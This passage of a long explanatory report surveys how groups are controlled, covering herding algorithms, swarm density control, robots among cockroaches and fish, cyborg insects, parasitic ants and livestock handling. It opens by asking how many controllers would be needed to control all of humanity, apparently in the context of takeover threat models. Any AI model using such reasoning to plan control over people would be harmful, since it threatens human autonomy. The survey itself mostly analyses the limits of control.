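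The example's arithmetic gives about 89,000 herders for eight billion people, but the model is too simple to show how many controllers humanity would need. It is set on a flat plane with no buildings, walls or hiding places. The researchers required herders to be faster than the targets because slower herders can get stuck in endless chases. Every target flees in the same simple way each time, whereas people can learn to ignore a herder, warn others, help each other escape or attack. Anyone who wanted tight control over people would also have to decide much more than where they stand.

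Better planning might reduce the number of herders needed, but finding the best plan is difficult even in simple models. In *Optimal Control Strategies for Multi-Agent Sheep Herding*, Brown, Garrity and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate the best routes for dogs herding sheep that do not flock. Their equations need eight variables for each animal, so even two dogs and one sheep require 24. One standard method often failed to find a solution. A second method, which used a linear approximation of the sheep's responses, could handle more animals. But the approximation failed when dogs came close to sheep, and some dogs got stuck beside individual animals. These problems were worst when the sheep outnumbered the dogs. A better numerical method might succeed where these two failed. However, Lama and di Bernardo's herders handled hundreds of targets without calculating an optimal route, because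 each kept checking where the nearby targets were and correcting its own position.

### Controlling density

Another way to avoid planning for each individual is to control a group's density, meaning how many members are in each part of a space. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (di Bernardo, 2026), a review of this approach, describes three steps. Engineers first replace the list of individual positions with a density map. They then work out how the density should flow to reach the desired pattern, and finally turn that flow into instructions for the individuals they control. The equations in the second step are no harder for a million individuals than for a hundred.

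The engineers may control only a few leaders, who steer a larger number of followers by repelling them. If everyone moves along a line, the followers' density *ρ*_F changes according to

∂*ρ*_F/∂*t* + ∂/∂*x* [*ρ*_F (*f* ∗ *ρ*_L)] = *D* ∂²*ρ*_F/∂*x*²

where *ρ*_L is the density of the leaders and *f* describes how a leader's push varies with distance. The expression *f* ∗ *ρ*_L adds up the pushes of all the leaders at each place. The term on the right describes followers spreading out through random movement, and *D* measures how strongly they do so. To hold the followers in an uneven pattern, the leaders have to push hard enough to cancel this spreading.

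Each pattern therefore requires a minimum number of leaders, which depends on how much the followers wander and on the strength and reach of the leaders' push. With disturbances added, leaders that used feedback to adjust to the followers' actual density reduced the remaining error by up to 90% compared with leaders that followed a fixed plan.

With this coarse kind of control, a controller can put 200 followers in one area and 100 in another without choosing which ones go where. By Ashby's reasoning, this requires far fewer different instructions than placing each follower separately. Followers who differ in speed or responsiveness are harder to manage. In one version of the method, the controller can make the resulting error arbitrarily small, but only by acting more forcefully.

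The evidence comes mainly from mathematics and simulation. In the physical experiments that di Bernardo reviews, up to 100 robots, all but a few of them virtual, formed various patterns. Every robot received its own instructions, so the experiments did not test whether a few leaders could steer an uncontrolled majority. Engineers still do not know how much error they introduce by converting between a smooth density and a limited number of individuals. They also lack good density models for populations whose members make discrete choices, such as whether to stay or leave.

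### Why five sheep are harder than fifty

Sheepdog trials use small groups of sheep because they are hard to control, although the square-root rule might suggest that small groups are always easy. Dogs routinely steer flocks of 50 or more, while competitors have to manage only four or five sheep, according to Scientific American's *What AI-herding scientists can learn from watching ‘sheepdog YouTube’*. In *Controlling noisy herds*, Chakrabortty and Bhamla (2024) studied why small groups are hard to control. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026.

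A lone sheep runs from a dog, and a sheep in a large flock runs towards the others. In a group of five, each animal keeps switching between these two responses. Strömbom's earlier simulations also suggested that flock size matters. When every sheep responded to the whole flock, larger flocks were less likely to split, so the dog spent a smaller share of its time collecting strays as flocks grew beyond 40.

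Chakrabortty and Bhamla recorded which of four directions, relative to the dog, each sheep faced in 21 videos of trials. They then built a model in which a sheep may turn at random, copy another sheep or react to the dog. In reacting to the dog, a sheep facing it panics and turns in any other direction, a sheep standing side-on turns away, and a sheep already facing away does nothing.

The model turns two shepherds' terms, pressure and lightness, into quantities. Pressure is how strongly a sheep facing the dog reacts to it, divided by how strongly sheep copy one another. Lightness compares a sheep's reaction when it stands side-on to the dog with its reaction when it faces the dog. A sheep with a lightness of 1 reacts equally in both positions, while one with a lightness of 0 ignores a dog at its side. Handlers call unresponsive animals heavy.

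In the simulations, more pressure made five sheep line up faster but did not keep them lined up for longer. How long they stayed in line depended only on how often they turned at random. Too much pressure made the sheep flee uncontrollably. A small group moves as a flock only within a narrow range of pressure, below which the sheep graze and above which they flee. That range is much wider for a large flock, so the dog has more room for error, but even a large flock can scatter if the threat is extreme.

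The best dogs deal with this by waiting. Individual sheep keep turning, and sooner or later they all happen to face the right way. The dog then increases the pressure to set them moving. When one turns off course, the dog pauses until they line up again. Bhamla Lab's *Controlling Noisy Herds*, a summary by the researchers, reports that 82% of the time, sheep moved only after the group had lined up correctly, and that 83% of the time, moving groups stopped when any sheep turned off course.

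Those percentages fit a dog that waits for the right moment to move the sheep, but they might arise partly because sheep prefer to walk when they all face the same way. The simulations separately support the first explanation. A simulated dog that tried to turn and move indecisive sheep at the same time lost control of them, while one that lined them up before moving them succeeded.

Indecision also lets a dog split a group, which competitors have to do on command. Light sheep are easy to herd but hard to split, because they panic and turn separately when caught between the dog and the handler. Heavier sheep tend to turn together from one side to the other, which gives the dog a brief opening as they turn. The heaviest sheep are also hard to split, because they ignore too much. In the model, splitting was easiest at a lightness of about 0.1.

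Chakrabortty and Bhamla then compared their indecisive sheep with simulated sheep that average all the influences on them. When random turning was rare, the averaging sheep reached the target sooner. When it was 10 times as frequent, the averaging sheep failed to arrive, while the indecisive sheep arrived slowly. The averaging sheep never split into two groups at any noise level.

The researchers next applied the same idea to a simulated swarm of 50 robots that had to follow a set path. One controller could see the path and pushed the robots along it. The researchers compared this method, which they called the Indecisive Swarm Algorithm, with two standard ones.

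| Method | What decides each robot's direction | Result when the controller pushed gently |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The controller and all the other robots, blended together | The swarm strayed and needed hard pushes at the edges of the path |
| Leader-following | Either the controller or one other robot, fixed from the start | The swarm strayed and tended to break into clusters |
| Indecisive | Either the controller or one other robot, chosen again at each step | The swarm stayed on the path |

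The indecisive robots also required the least control energy. The saving was greatest when the robots changed whom they listened to exactly as often as they updated their direction. Georgia Tech's *Sheepdogs Reveal a Better Way to Guide Robot Swarms* explains the result by comparing the swarm to a crowd in a smoky room where only one person can see the exit. That person's guess has little effect if everyone averages everyone else's guesses, but the right direction can spread if people follow one person at a time and keep switching.

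Georgia Tech describes the comparison of all three methods as a test under noisy conditions. But in the 2024 version of the paper, the robots in the path test never turned at random, and the indecisive method's only randomness came from switching. That version's support for the claim about noise is therefore stronger for averaging, where it comes from the sheep simulations, than for leader-following.

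The result still adds to earlier research on changing networks, in which a controller could save energy only if it knew future contacts. Chakrabortty and Bhamla's controller did not know which robot would listen to it next. But its task was easier, because it only had to get the whole swarm moving the same way, while controllers in the earlier work had to be able to reach any chosen state. The engineers also decided how the robots would respond, whereas a shepherd can only use the indecision that sheep already have.

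### Leading and driving

All of these herders depend on animals moving away from them, and an animal that walks towards the dog can ruin the manoeuvre. *Re-Solving the Shepherding Problem* (Strömbom, Hoitt and Cloud, 2026) changes the 2014 algorithm to handle this. If the nearest animal is approaching, the controller heads for the destination and lets the animal follow. If no animal is approaching, it goes back to collecting and driving. It does not need to know beforehand which animals will follow, because it can detect whether the nearest one is getting closer.

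The researchers simulated groups of 46 animals, varying the proportion of followers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They ran each method 100 times at each proportion.

| Method | When it delivered the whole group |
|---|---|
| Driving only | Only when every animal fled |
| Leading only | Only when every animal followed |
| Leading when possible and driving otherwise | At every proportion |

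A few followers were enough to make driving fail, because they kept approaching the controller and it could not stay behind the group. Leading brought the followers to the target but left behind the animals that fled. With the mixed method, the controller usually took the followers first and then returned for the rest.

The controller also worked when animals switched between following and fleeing. It delivered the whole group within 6,000 steps when each animal had up to a 1% chance of switching at each step, but some runs exceeded that limit when animals switched more often. Without a time limit, it succeeded even when animals switched every other step on average, although it usually needed up to about 20,000 steps and occasionally far more.

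These simulations made the task easier in some respects. The controller knew where every animal was, and the pull between neighbours had a weight of 1.5 instead of the 1.05 typical of the 2014 model, so the animals grouped together more strongly. Each simulated animal also either followed or fled, whereas a real one might stand and watch.

The ability to switch between driving and leading matters because animals get used to robots. A robot that can only drive animals becomes useless when they stop fearing it, but one that can also lead may still be able to move them. Leading could also spare animals the stress and injuries that herding by fear can cause. However, it gives the controller less power, since it works only while the animals are willing to follow. Strömbom and colleagues note that researchers have already trained or persuaded some live animals to follow robots.

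## Robots and animals that influence other animals

Herding robots work from outside a group, by chasing its members or getting them to follow. Robots can also join a group and take part in its decisions, which biologists have tried with cockroaches and fish. Some animals influence other species in comparable ways, including ants that tend aphids and ants that raise captured workers of other species. In many of these natural cases, the controller is no more intelligent than the animals it controls.

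### Robots among cockroaches

American cockroaches rest together in dark places. In *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007) tested whether a few robots could change where a group rests. They put groups of either 16 cockroaches or 12 cockroaches and four robots in a round arena, a metre across, for three hours. The arena had two shelters, which were plastic discs hung above the floor. Each had room for about 30 cockroaches, so the whole group could fit under either one.

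The robots were small boxes that didn't look like cockroaches but smelled like them. Cockroaches recognise one another by a blend of hydrocarbons on their bodies. The researchers extracted this blend from adult males and wrapped each robot in filter paper that carried the same amount per square centimetre as a live insect. A cockroach stayed in contact with a scented robot for 7.5 seconds on average, compared with 9.5 seconds with another cockroach and 2.5 seconds with an unscented robot. In Scientific American's *Robotic Roaches Mess with Real Bugs' Minds*, Halloy says that getting the cockroaches to accept the robots was the hardest part of the experiment.

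The robots also behaved like cockroaches. They wandered at random, stopped under shelters and stayed longer when others were there. When both shelters were equally dark, the mixed groups settled under one of them in 28 of 30 trials. The researchers then made one shelter lighter and reprogrammed the robots to stay longer under it.

| Group | Chose the dark shelter | Chose the light shelter |
|---|---|---|
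| 16 cockroaches | 73% | 27% |
| 12 cockroaches and 4 robots | 39% | 61% |

These percentages exclude about a quarter of the trials, in which the group never settled on one shelter. When all trials are counted, the robots raised the share in which the group settled under the light shelter from a fifth to a little under half.

In the 39% of cases where a mixed group chose the dark shelter, the cockroaches had drawn the robots there. The robots responded to the presence of others just as the insects did, so they stayed in the dark once enough cockroaches had gathered around them.

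Four robots could change the outcome because cockroaches tend to rest where others are resting. The insects entered the light and dark shelters equally often but left the light one sooner. With the same number of companions, a cockroach was about a quarter less likely to leave the dark shelter than the light one in any given second. The number of companions made a much bigger difference than the darkness did, as the measurements from the light shelter show.

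| Cockroaches under the light shelter | Chance that each one leaves in a given second | Average stay at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 15 seconds |
| 2 | 4.1% | 24 seconds |
| 3 | 1.7% | 1 minute |
| 4 | 0.8% | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 0.4% | 4 minutes |
| 6 | 0.3% | 5½ minutes |

The researchers matched the scent so that one robot had about as much influence as one cockroach. Suppose all four robots are resting under the light shelter when a cockroach walks in. It is now one of five, so it stays for about four minutes on average. In an empty dark shelter, it would leave after about 20 seconds. The next cockroach to join makes six and stays even longer. A small lead therefore grows until most of the group is under one shelter. The same process favours the dark shelter if several cockroaches happen to gather there first.

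Biologists call this positive feedback because each arrival makes the next one more likely to stay. It amplifies small differences, whereas a sheepdog uses feedback to correct errors. The robots were an informed minority, meaning the few members of a group that know or prefer an option and influence the rest by their behaviour. Psychologists have looked for similar tipping points in human groups.

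The robots brought the group to a single choice without changing what any cockroach preferred, but they made up a quarter of the group and still failed two times in five. Halloy and colleagues could have programmed them to ignore the cockroaches and stay in the light. In a separate test, they left a motionless scented robot under one shelter and an unscented one under the other. In more than 66% of trials, at least eight of the 10 cockroaches ended up with the scented robot. A person has to decide where to put a lure like this, whereas the mobile robots found the shelters and joined the group on their own.

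### Robots among fish and birds

A robot that never gives way may also have trouble fitting into a group. *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal* (Papaspyros, Bonnet and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of controlling an artificial zebrafish. A small robot under the tank used magnets to pull the artificial fish. Five live zebrafish swam with it in a ring-shaped channel, where they could swim only clockwise or anticlockwise.

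With the "follower" program, the robot always headed for the densest part of the shoal. With the "despotic" program, it always swam clockwise. With the third program, it chose a direction every quarter of a second. It usually adopted the direction of the neighbouring fish, giving the nearest ones the most weight, but sometimes chose the opposite direction, especially when few fish were ahead. The researchers ran 10 half-hour experiments with each program and 10 with six live fish and no robot.

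| Robot's program | Times per minute that the shoal reversed direction | Average distance between fish, in degrees around the ring |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 12.4 | 35 |
| Follower | 8.3 | 65 |
| Despotic | 7.9 | 59 |
| Following and leading | 11.9 | 51 |

The shoal behaved most normally with the robot that both followed and led. That robot was also the group's most successful member at starting reversals in 70% of its experiments, compared with 20% for the robot that only followed. By chance, each of the six swimmers would come first in about 17% of experiments. The researchers concluded that fish accept a robot as a member of the shoal only if it responds to them.

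Starting a reversal takes much less control than choosing where a shoal goes, however. The third program had no preferred direction, so its success shows only that the fish often turned when the robot did. The despotic robot was programmed to make the shoal swim clockwise. It disrupted the group, but the shoal still swam clockwise about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the robot had no effect. A robot may have to compromise on its programmed direction for the fish to accept it, but this experiment did not measure how much.

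Engineers have mostly used fear to influence birds. *The hybrid bio-robotic swarm as a powerful tool for collective motion research* (Ayali and Kaminka, 2023) mentions a commercial drone that looks like a falcon and flaps its wings, which a human pilot uses to drive flocks away from dangerous areas. Herding birds to a chosen place would be harder, because the drone would have to steer the flock like a sheepdog and birds can also escape upwards.

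Ayali and Kaminka note that most experiments with animal groups use one robot or very few, because many robots moving together are difficult to control. They have built 50 robots to move among young locusts, mostly in groups of 10 to 50 insects, whereas wild locust swarms can contain millions.

### Electrodes that steer single insects

Engineers can steer an insect more directly by stimulating its nerves, muscles or sense organs with electrodes. In *Cyborg insect factory*, Lin, Vuong and colleagues (2025) used a robotic arm to fit Madagascar hissing cockroaches with electronic backpacks. The electrodes pierce a soft membrane behind the hard shield at the front of the insect's body. A pulse on one side makes the foreleg on that side contract, and the cockroach turns the other way. Pulses on both sides slow it down.

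In tests with five insects, the turns averaged 71 degrees to the left and 80 degrees to the right, and the slowing pulse cut walking speed by 68%. The arm fitted each backpack in 68 seconds, while a person takes about 15 minutes. It succeeded with at least 80% of cockroaches up to 6 cm long but only 13% of those longer than 6.5 cm, mostly because the hooks were too small for their bodies. A larger mount raised the success rate for big insects to 80%.

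Turning an insect once is easier than keeping it on a route. In *Burst Stimulation for Sustained Locomotion Control and Autonomous Navigation*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a computer guide darkling beetles along a curved path about 1.1 metres long. Cameras tracked each beetle, and the computer used this feedback to choose the next stimulation pulse. With corrections every second, 73% of trials succeeded, and the beetles strayed from the path by about 12 mm on average, half a body length. Success rates for the five beetles ranged from 62% to 94%. The researchers accidentally ended seven trials early and counted them as failures, so the true success rate may be slightly higher.

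The beetles responded less and less as the pulses continued. With continuous stimulation at the highest frequencies, each pulse turned a beetle about 0.8 degrees less than the one before. The beetle may have been learning to ignore the signal, or the contact between the electrode and the tissue may have deteriorated. Le and colleagues then split each pulse train into four short bursts with rests between them. This slowed the decline by 30% at the highest frequencies and produced turns about 52% larger across frequencies.

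*Construction, Control, and Application of Cyborg Animal* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews such work in rats, pigeons, fish and insects, and reports similar difficulties. The effect of the same stimulus varies between members of a species, and even in one animal at different times. Control also lasts only briefly. In one experiment it describes, a rat with electrodes in its brain and a camera on its back got through a field of obstacles in only 65% of attempts.

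Electrodes give a controller much finer control over each target than scented robots do, but they require much more work per target. Fitting electrodes to 1,000 cockroaches at 68 seconds each would take about 19 hours, and every insect would then need its own commands. In Le and colleagues' best runs, guiding one beetle for 61 seconds took 42 pulses. Halloy and colleagues' four robots influenced 12 cockroaches without individual commands because the insects passed the influence on, but the robots could influence only where the group rested.

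### What short trials leave out

The cockroach trials lasted three hours, the zebrafish experiments half an hour and the beetle runs five minutes at most. Halloy and colleagues tested each cockroach only once, which made the trials independent but gave no insect a second chance to find out that the robots were impostors. After repeated encounters with the same robots, a cockroach might learn to avoid them, or it might get used to them and become easier to lead. The beetles' fading responses show that an effect can weaken within a few dozen pulses.

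The animals also could not leave. An electric fence kept the cockroaches in the arena, and walls kept the zebrafish in their channel. The researchers had confined the animals and reduced their options to two before the robots did anything. Outside the arena, a cockroach that disliked both shelters could go elsewhere.

Short trials also leave out most side effects. Resting in a lighter place might expose wild cockroaches to more predators, but no predator could enter the arena. The animals also don't have time to breed, so researchers cannot tell from a trial whether those that resist the robots would leave more offspring. Ants that exploit other insects provide some evidence about effects over longer periods.

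### Ants that tend aphids

Many ants feed on honeydew, a sugary liquid that aphids excrete, and protect the aphids from predators in return. An ant colony does best if its aphids stay close together within its territory, but an aphid may do better to leave a crowded or dying plant. Ants limit these departures by biting the wings off winged aphids and with chemicals that can keep young aphids from growing wings.

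*Ant semiochemicals limit apterous aphid dispersal* (Oliver, Mashanova and colleagues, 2007) found that ants also slow down wingless aphids. Camera measurements showed that aphids walked much more slowly on filter paper that ants had crossed than on clean paper, so the chemicals in the ants' footprints were enough to slow them. The presence of ants significantly delayed aphids' departure from a dead leaf, which they would normally leave to look for food.

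It is less clear whether this harms the aphids. If an aphid walks away mainly to escape predators, it could benefit from staying near the ants that guard it. But if it leaves mainly to avoid competition, Oliver and colleagues suggest the ants' influence could harm it. Discover's *Ants herd aphids with tranquilisers in their footsteps* adds that aphids that stay in one place are exposed for generations to parasitic wasps that can get past the ants. Ants also carry some aphids to new plants within their territory, so they influence both whether aphids leave and where they go.

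The ants leave the chemicals in their footprints as they walk, and every aphid that crosses the footprints slows down. This takes little effort even for a large group, because the ants do not have to watch each aphid or work out where it is heading. However, the chemicals only reduce movement and do not make aphids do anything new.

### Captive ants that kill their captors' brood

Slave-making ants depend on workers of other species. The North American species *Protomognathus americanus*, which some biologists now place in the genus *Temnothorax*, raids the nests of smaller *Temnothorax* ants, kills the adults and carries off the larvae and pupae. According to *Species-specific genes under selection characterize the co-evolution of slavemaker and host lifestyles*, the raiders release a chemical that makes the defenders panic, which prevents an organised evacuation. A nest contains only about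 five slave-maker workers on average. They cannot care for themselves, so the captives feed them, look for food and raise their young.

Young ants learn the smell of the nest where they emerge and treat its inhabitants as their own colony, so the captors don't have to force the captives to do this work. *Enslaved ants* (Czechowski and Godzińska, 2014) lists many cases in which captives defended their captors' nest or joined raids on free members of their own species. Captives do the tasks they would have done at home, but for the benefit of another species. This control can last for the rest of a captive's life, but it isn't tight, because the captors mostly redirect the ants' inclinations rather than override them.

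Slave-making ants' control over their captives breaks down when the captors' young reach the pupal stage. *First Evidence for Slave Rebellion* (Achenbach and Foitzik, 2009) found that captive workers killed two-thirds of the female pupae in the slave-makers' nests. *The rebellion of the ant slaves* (Yong, 2009) gives further details of the study, which covered 88 colonies. Captives tore the pupa apart in about 30% of the killings, and in another 53% they moved it out of the nest chamber, where it died of neglect. The death rate was 83% for pupae that would have become queens but only 3% for males, which take no part in raids. The slave-makers never attacked their own pupae.

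Later research found the same behaviour in three American states, at quite different rates. The survival figures come from *Slave rebellion is widespread in ants* (Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, 2012).

| Pupae | Share that survived |
|---|---|
| Slave-makers' pupae, West Virginia | 27% |
| Slave-makers' pupae, New York | 49% |
| Slave-makers' pupae, Ohio | 58% |
| Host species' pupae in their own free nests | 85% |

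About 95% of the slave-makers' young survive the larval stage, apparently because the captives cannot tell the larvae from their own. But pupae carry chemical cues on their skin that the captives can detect. *When ants stir up a rebellion*, from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, summarises the ants' rule as "Kill everything with the wrong scent", which the captives can follow without understanding their situation.

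Such resistance could evolve through the captives' relatives in nearby nests, which can pass on a tendency to rebel. Biologists had doubted that it could evolve, since the captives themselves do not normally reproduce. The relatives benefit because killing the pupae keeps the slave-maker colony small, and small colonies carry out fewer and less destructive raids. The regional differences fit this explanation. In West Virginia, where captives killed the most pupae, the neighbouring nests were more often close relatives of the captives. In New York, the host ants are very aggressive and often fight off the raid itself.

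These rates may not hold in the wild. Czechowski and Godzińska pointed out that researchers had seen captives kill the brood only in laboratory colonies. They quoted James Trager, who studies amazon ants, a different group of slave-makers. He has seen amazon colonies last for years in the field, but in captivity their host workers almost always rebel. Laboratory conditions can therefore make control look weaker than it is, as well as stronger.

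Captives sometimes get away. In a Polish forest, captives from one amazon ant colony kept moving into small satellite nests a few metres from the main one. The amazon ants raided these nests and carried back up to 2,000–3,000 captives in an afternoon. The captives did not resist, but the satellite nests filled up again through underground passages. The next year, Czechowski found at least six small nests further away, which the amazon ants also raided. Escaped captives that had adopted queens of their own species had probably founded these nests.

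In another set of experiments, Czechowski added wood ant pupae to 21 colonies of a slave-making species that does not usually capture wood ants. By the following season, the wood ants in eight of the colonies had acquired queens and were raising their own young. Four of the eight permanently became wood ant colonies, and the slave-makers recovered in the other four.

### Control without intelligence

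Some parasitic ants get another species' workers to kill their own mother. Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide* describes how newly mated queens of two ant species sneak into another species' nest and spray its queen with a liquid. The workers then kill her, and the intruder takes her place and starts laying eggs. Keizo Takasuka, one of the researchers, told ScienceAlert that the spray probably masks the queen's normal scent with one that the workers attack. The team suspects the liquid is formic acid but has not confirmed it. The intruder retreats after spraying because the workers would attack her too if they smelled the liquid on her.

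Even an organism without a brain can control an animal. Fungi of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* infect carpenter ants, which then climb a plant and clamp their jaws onto it before they die. The fungus grows out of the dead ant and releases its spores. The fungus and the parasitic queen have each evolved a way to trigger one particular response, which the ant's own body carries out, so neither has to predict what an ant will do in general.

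More intelligent animals also exploit the fixed responses of their prey. Small fish bunch together when a predator threatens them, much as sheep do near a dog. Dolphins circle a school until it forms a tight ball and then take turns feeding from it, while humpback whales blow curtains of bubbles that fish are reluctant to cross. The predators may need intelligence to coordinate such a hunt, but it works only because the fish keep responding in the same way. The predators also need to control the fish only until they finish feeding.

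These cases show that a simple controller can have a large effect if its targets respond reliably to a signal and cannot easily tell a false signal from a real one. The slave-making ants have even lost some of their own ability to sense chemicals. *Convergent Loss of Chemoreceptors across Independent Origins of Slave-Making in Ants* compares three species that evolved slave-making separately and finds that all three have lost some smell and taste receptors. Their captives do most of the work that would require those senses.

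This kind of control is narrow, however. The parasitic queen can make workers attack whatever carries the wrong scent, but she cannot use the same spray to make them dig a tunnel. A slave-maker gets the whole range of a worker's normal behaviour but little else. Biologists also see only the successes, because parasites whose methods failed left no descendants. Only about 60 ant species, roughly 0.5% of the total, are known to make slaves.

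Targets can evolve resistance to false signals because those that detect them have an advantage. *Genomic Signatures of Selection Across Climate Gradients and a Geographic Mosaic* describes this process in the slave-making ant *americanus* and one of its hosts. The slave-makers carry fewer of the chemicals that ants use to recognise strangers. In areas where slave-makers live, the scents of host colonies have become more varied, which makes them harder to match. Birds have evolved similar defences against cuckoos, which lay eggs in other birds' nests. Some hosts have become better at spotting foreign eggs, and some cuckoos have evolved eggs that are harder to spot. Yong describes an Australian bird, the superb fairy-wren, that accepts the egg but can recognise and reject the chick.

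Such changes take many generations, as does the spread of resistance to poisons among pests. Neither side plans its next move, so a slave-maker whose pupae start dying has to wait for a useful mutation. A controller that could learn might find a new signal within days, but targets that could learn might stop responding to it just as quickly, without waiting for the most easily fooled among them to die out.

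## How livestock are kept under control

Farmers decide where their animals live, what they eat, which of them breed and when they die. Ants that tend aphids, by contrast, influence little more than where the aphids go. Livestock keeping is therefore the strongest evidence that a more capable species can closely control very large numbers of less capable animals for a very long time.

Using data compiled from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* reports that people slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024. That is nearly 11 for every person alive, or about 240 million a day. Most were chickens. *Global Poultry Feed Protein Sources* (Qadeer, 2026), which also uses FAO data, reports that 32.2 billion chickens were alive at one time in 2024, more than double the 14.8 billion in 2000. FAO's *Agricultural production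 statistics 2010–2024* (2025) reports that the world produced 374 million tonnes of meat, 985 million tonnes of milk and 100 million tonnes of eggs in 2024.

*Defining a Farmed Animal* (Javanaud and Poore, 2026) counts an animal as under human control when people largely determine its location, its opportunities for natural behaviour and its welfare, and treats this control as a matter of degree. Factory farms are at one extreme and hold 74% of farmed land animals, or about 23 billion at any time, according to an estimate reported by Green Queen. Small flocks that wander around a village and find part of their own food are at the other. About 80% of rural households in developing countries raise poultry, according to FAO's *Gateway to poultry production and products*.

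Farming determines the main facts of an animal's life more completely than any of the herding experiments did. It still falls short of tight control over behavior, because even on a factory farm nobody directs when a hen drinks or which way she walks.

### Confinement and supplied food

Farmers keep animals in place mainly with walls and fences, because these limit the animals' movements without the farmer having to respond. Confinement also gives farmers control over breeding, because they can keep males away from females. Many use artificial insemination, which lets them choose both parents of each animal.

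A farmer who supplies all the food largely determines how fast the animals grow, and can bring them to a place by putting feed there. On dairy farms with milking robots, the cows walk into the robot by themselves, mainly because it dispenses feed.

Breeding has made farm animals more dependent on people. The campaign group Compassion in World Farming reports in *Egg laying hens* that the red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of chickens, lays around a dozen eggs a year, while a modern commercial hen lays about 300. Laying that many eggs requires a much richer diet than a hen would be likely to find by foraging, so escape would do her little good. FAO notes that these more productive birds also need expert management.

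This method is expensive. Feed accounts for 60–70% of the cost of producing poultry, according to Qadeer, and world output of manufactured feed for all animals reached 1.44 billion tons in 2025 (DairyNews.today, *Global Feed Production Rises by 2.9% in 2025 to 1.44 Billion Tons*). The keeper also has to supply feed without long interruptions. A shepherd can leave a flock on good pasture for a while, but a farmer whose feed deliveries stop has only days to find more.

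### Breeding foxes for tameness

Farmers have changed their animals' temperaments as well as their bodies, but nobody recorded how the first domestications happened. In 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment in Novosibirsk, Russia, to reproduce the process with silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox.

*Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a genetic study of the foxes, reports that the breeders first excluded fearful and aggressive foxes from breeding, and then selected for friendliness towards people. They also tried to limit inbreeding, to keep enough genetic variety for selection to continue. *Human Social Evolution* adds that most of the original foxes reacted to a gloved hand with fear, aggression or both, and that the breeders selected about the tamest 10% of each generation.

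By the sixth generation, some of the foxes were significantly tamer. The tame line now has about 300 breeding animals, which seek out people and play with them much as puppies do. Many also developed floppy ears, curly tails, shorter snouts and new coat patterns, and their mating became less strictly seasonal.

A standard formula in animal breeding shows how a trait can change so quickly:

*R* = *h*²*S*

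Here *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed their generation's average, *h*² is the share of the differences between animals that comes from genes they can pass on in this way, and *R* is how far the offspring's average moves. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 10% are on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If *h*² is one-third, the average then rises by about 0.58 standard deviations per generation, or 3.5 in six generations, which would make the typical fox tamer than all but about one in 4,000 of the founders. Real populations usually respond more slowly as the useful variation runs out. But the calculation requires no new mutations, and the genetic study also concluded from the speed of the change that selection acted on variation the founders already had.

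Comparisons with other foxes support the result. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a review of fur farming, describes a test of 12–19 foxes descended from a line that breeders had selected over more than 30 generations. These foxes were more willing than 9–10 ordinary Finnish farm foxes to take food from a person's hand, and they had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood, both before and after being caught and restrained. Crosses between the two groups had intermediate results, as one would expect if the difference is inherited. The samples were small, but the hormone measurements make it less likely that the foxes had merely learned to put up with people.

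The experiment is weaker evidence about how fast people could tame a wild species. The founders came from fur farms, where foxes had been bred for about 50 years. *Fear and Foxes*, a teaching guide to the research, points out that if they were already partly tame, the speed of the change is hard to judge. It also warns that the breeders may have let appearance influence which foxes they chose. Biologists also disagree about what caused the physical changes, though this doesn't affect the evidence that the foxes' behaviour changed. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes the traits that domestic animals share to changes in reproduction, so floppy ears may not be a by-product of friendliness.

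Selection gave the breeders great influence over the temperament of the population, but none over that of a fox already born. They had to wait for each new generation and exclude most of it from breeding. Selection also produced only a general disposition, so a friendly fox comes up to people but won't necessarily go into a crate on request.

### Moving animals by their flight zone

Farmers have to move animals to new pastures, milking parlours and lorries, and most of the animals are not tame enough to lead. Handlers instead use an animal's flight zone, the space around it that it tries to keep clear of threats. Alberta Agriculture says the zone may extend 90 metres around a cow on open range, but only 1.5 to 7.5 metres around cattle in a feedlot, where they see people more often. Bad experiences with handlers make the zone larger.

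The animal scientist Temple Grandin, in *Understanding Flight Zone and Point of Balance for Low Stress Handling*, explains how to use it:

1. The handler approaches until the animals turn to face them. The handler is now close enough for the animals to pay attention but still outside the flight zone.
2. When the handler steps inside the zone, the animals turn away and start to move.
3. The handler's position sets the direction. An animal goes forward if the person is behind its point of balance, usually the shoulder, and backs up if the person is in front of it.
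4. As soon as the animal is moving the right way, the handler steps back out of the zone. Cattle learn that going where the handler wants makes the pressure stop.

In a chute, a passage one animal wide, the handler can move a whole line by walking past it from front to back. Each animal steps forward as the handler passes its shoulder, so the handler doesn't need to prod them one by one. With a herd in the open, the handler walks in a zigzag, entering the herd's flight zone when walking against the herd's direction and leaving it when walking the same way.

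Releasing the pressure at the right moment can matter more than applying it. Chris Schachtschneider of Oregon State University loaded bulls into trailers without special pens or chutes. Whenever a bull looked at the trailer or took a step towards it, he eased the pressure. He warns handlers to resist the urge to push harder when an animal is nearly at the gate.

Too much pressure makes cattle run, rear up or turn back past the handler, and once excited they take 20 to 30 minutes to calm down. Grandin also advises against chasing a few stragglers, because the movement of the herd will draw them back. The simulated sheepdog of Strömbom and his colleagues, by contrast, spent much of its time fetching stragglers. A handler in a fenced pasture can wait more easily, since a stray cow cannot get far.

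These rules are simple because they rely on a response that nearly all herd animals share. They are less exact when animals are less confined. On open pasture, an animal's point of balance may be just behind its eye instead of at its shoulder, and it varies with how the animal is moving in the group. AMPC's *Handling Livestock Principles*, an Australian meat industry guide, adds that single animals may behave differently from the group. Very tame animals have no flight zone, so handlers have to lead them instead of driving them. Building the trust this requires takes time, which is one reason a farmer might not want every animal to be as friendly as Belyaev's foxes.

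### Fences that exist only in a collar

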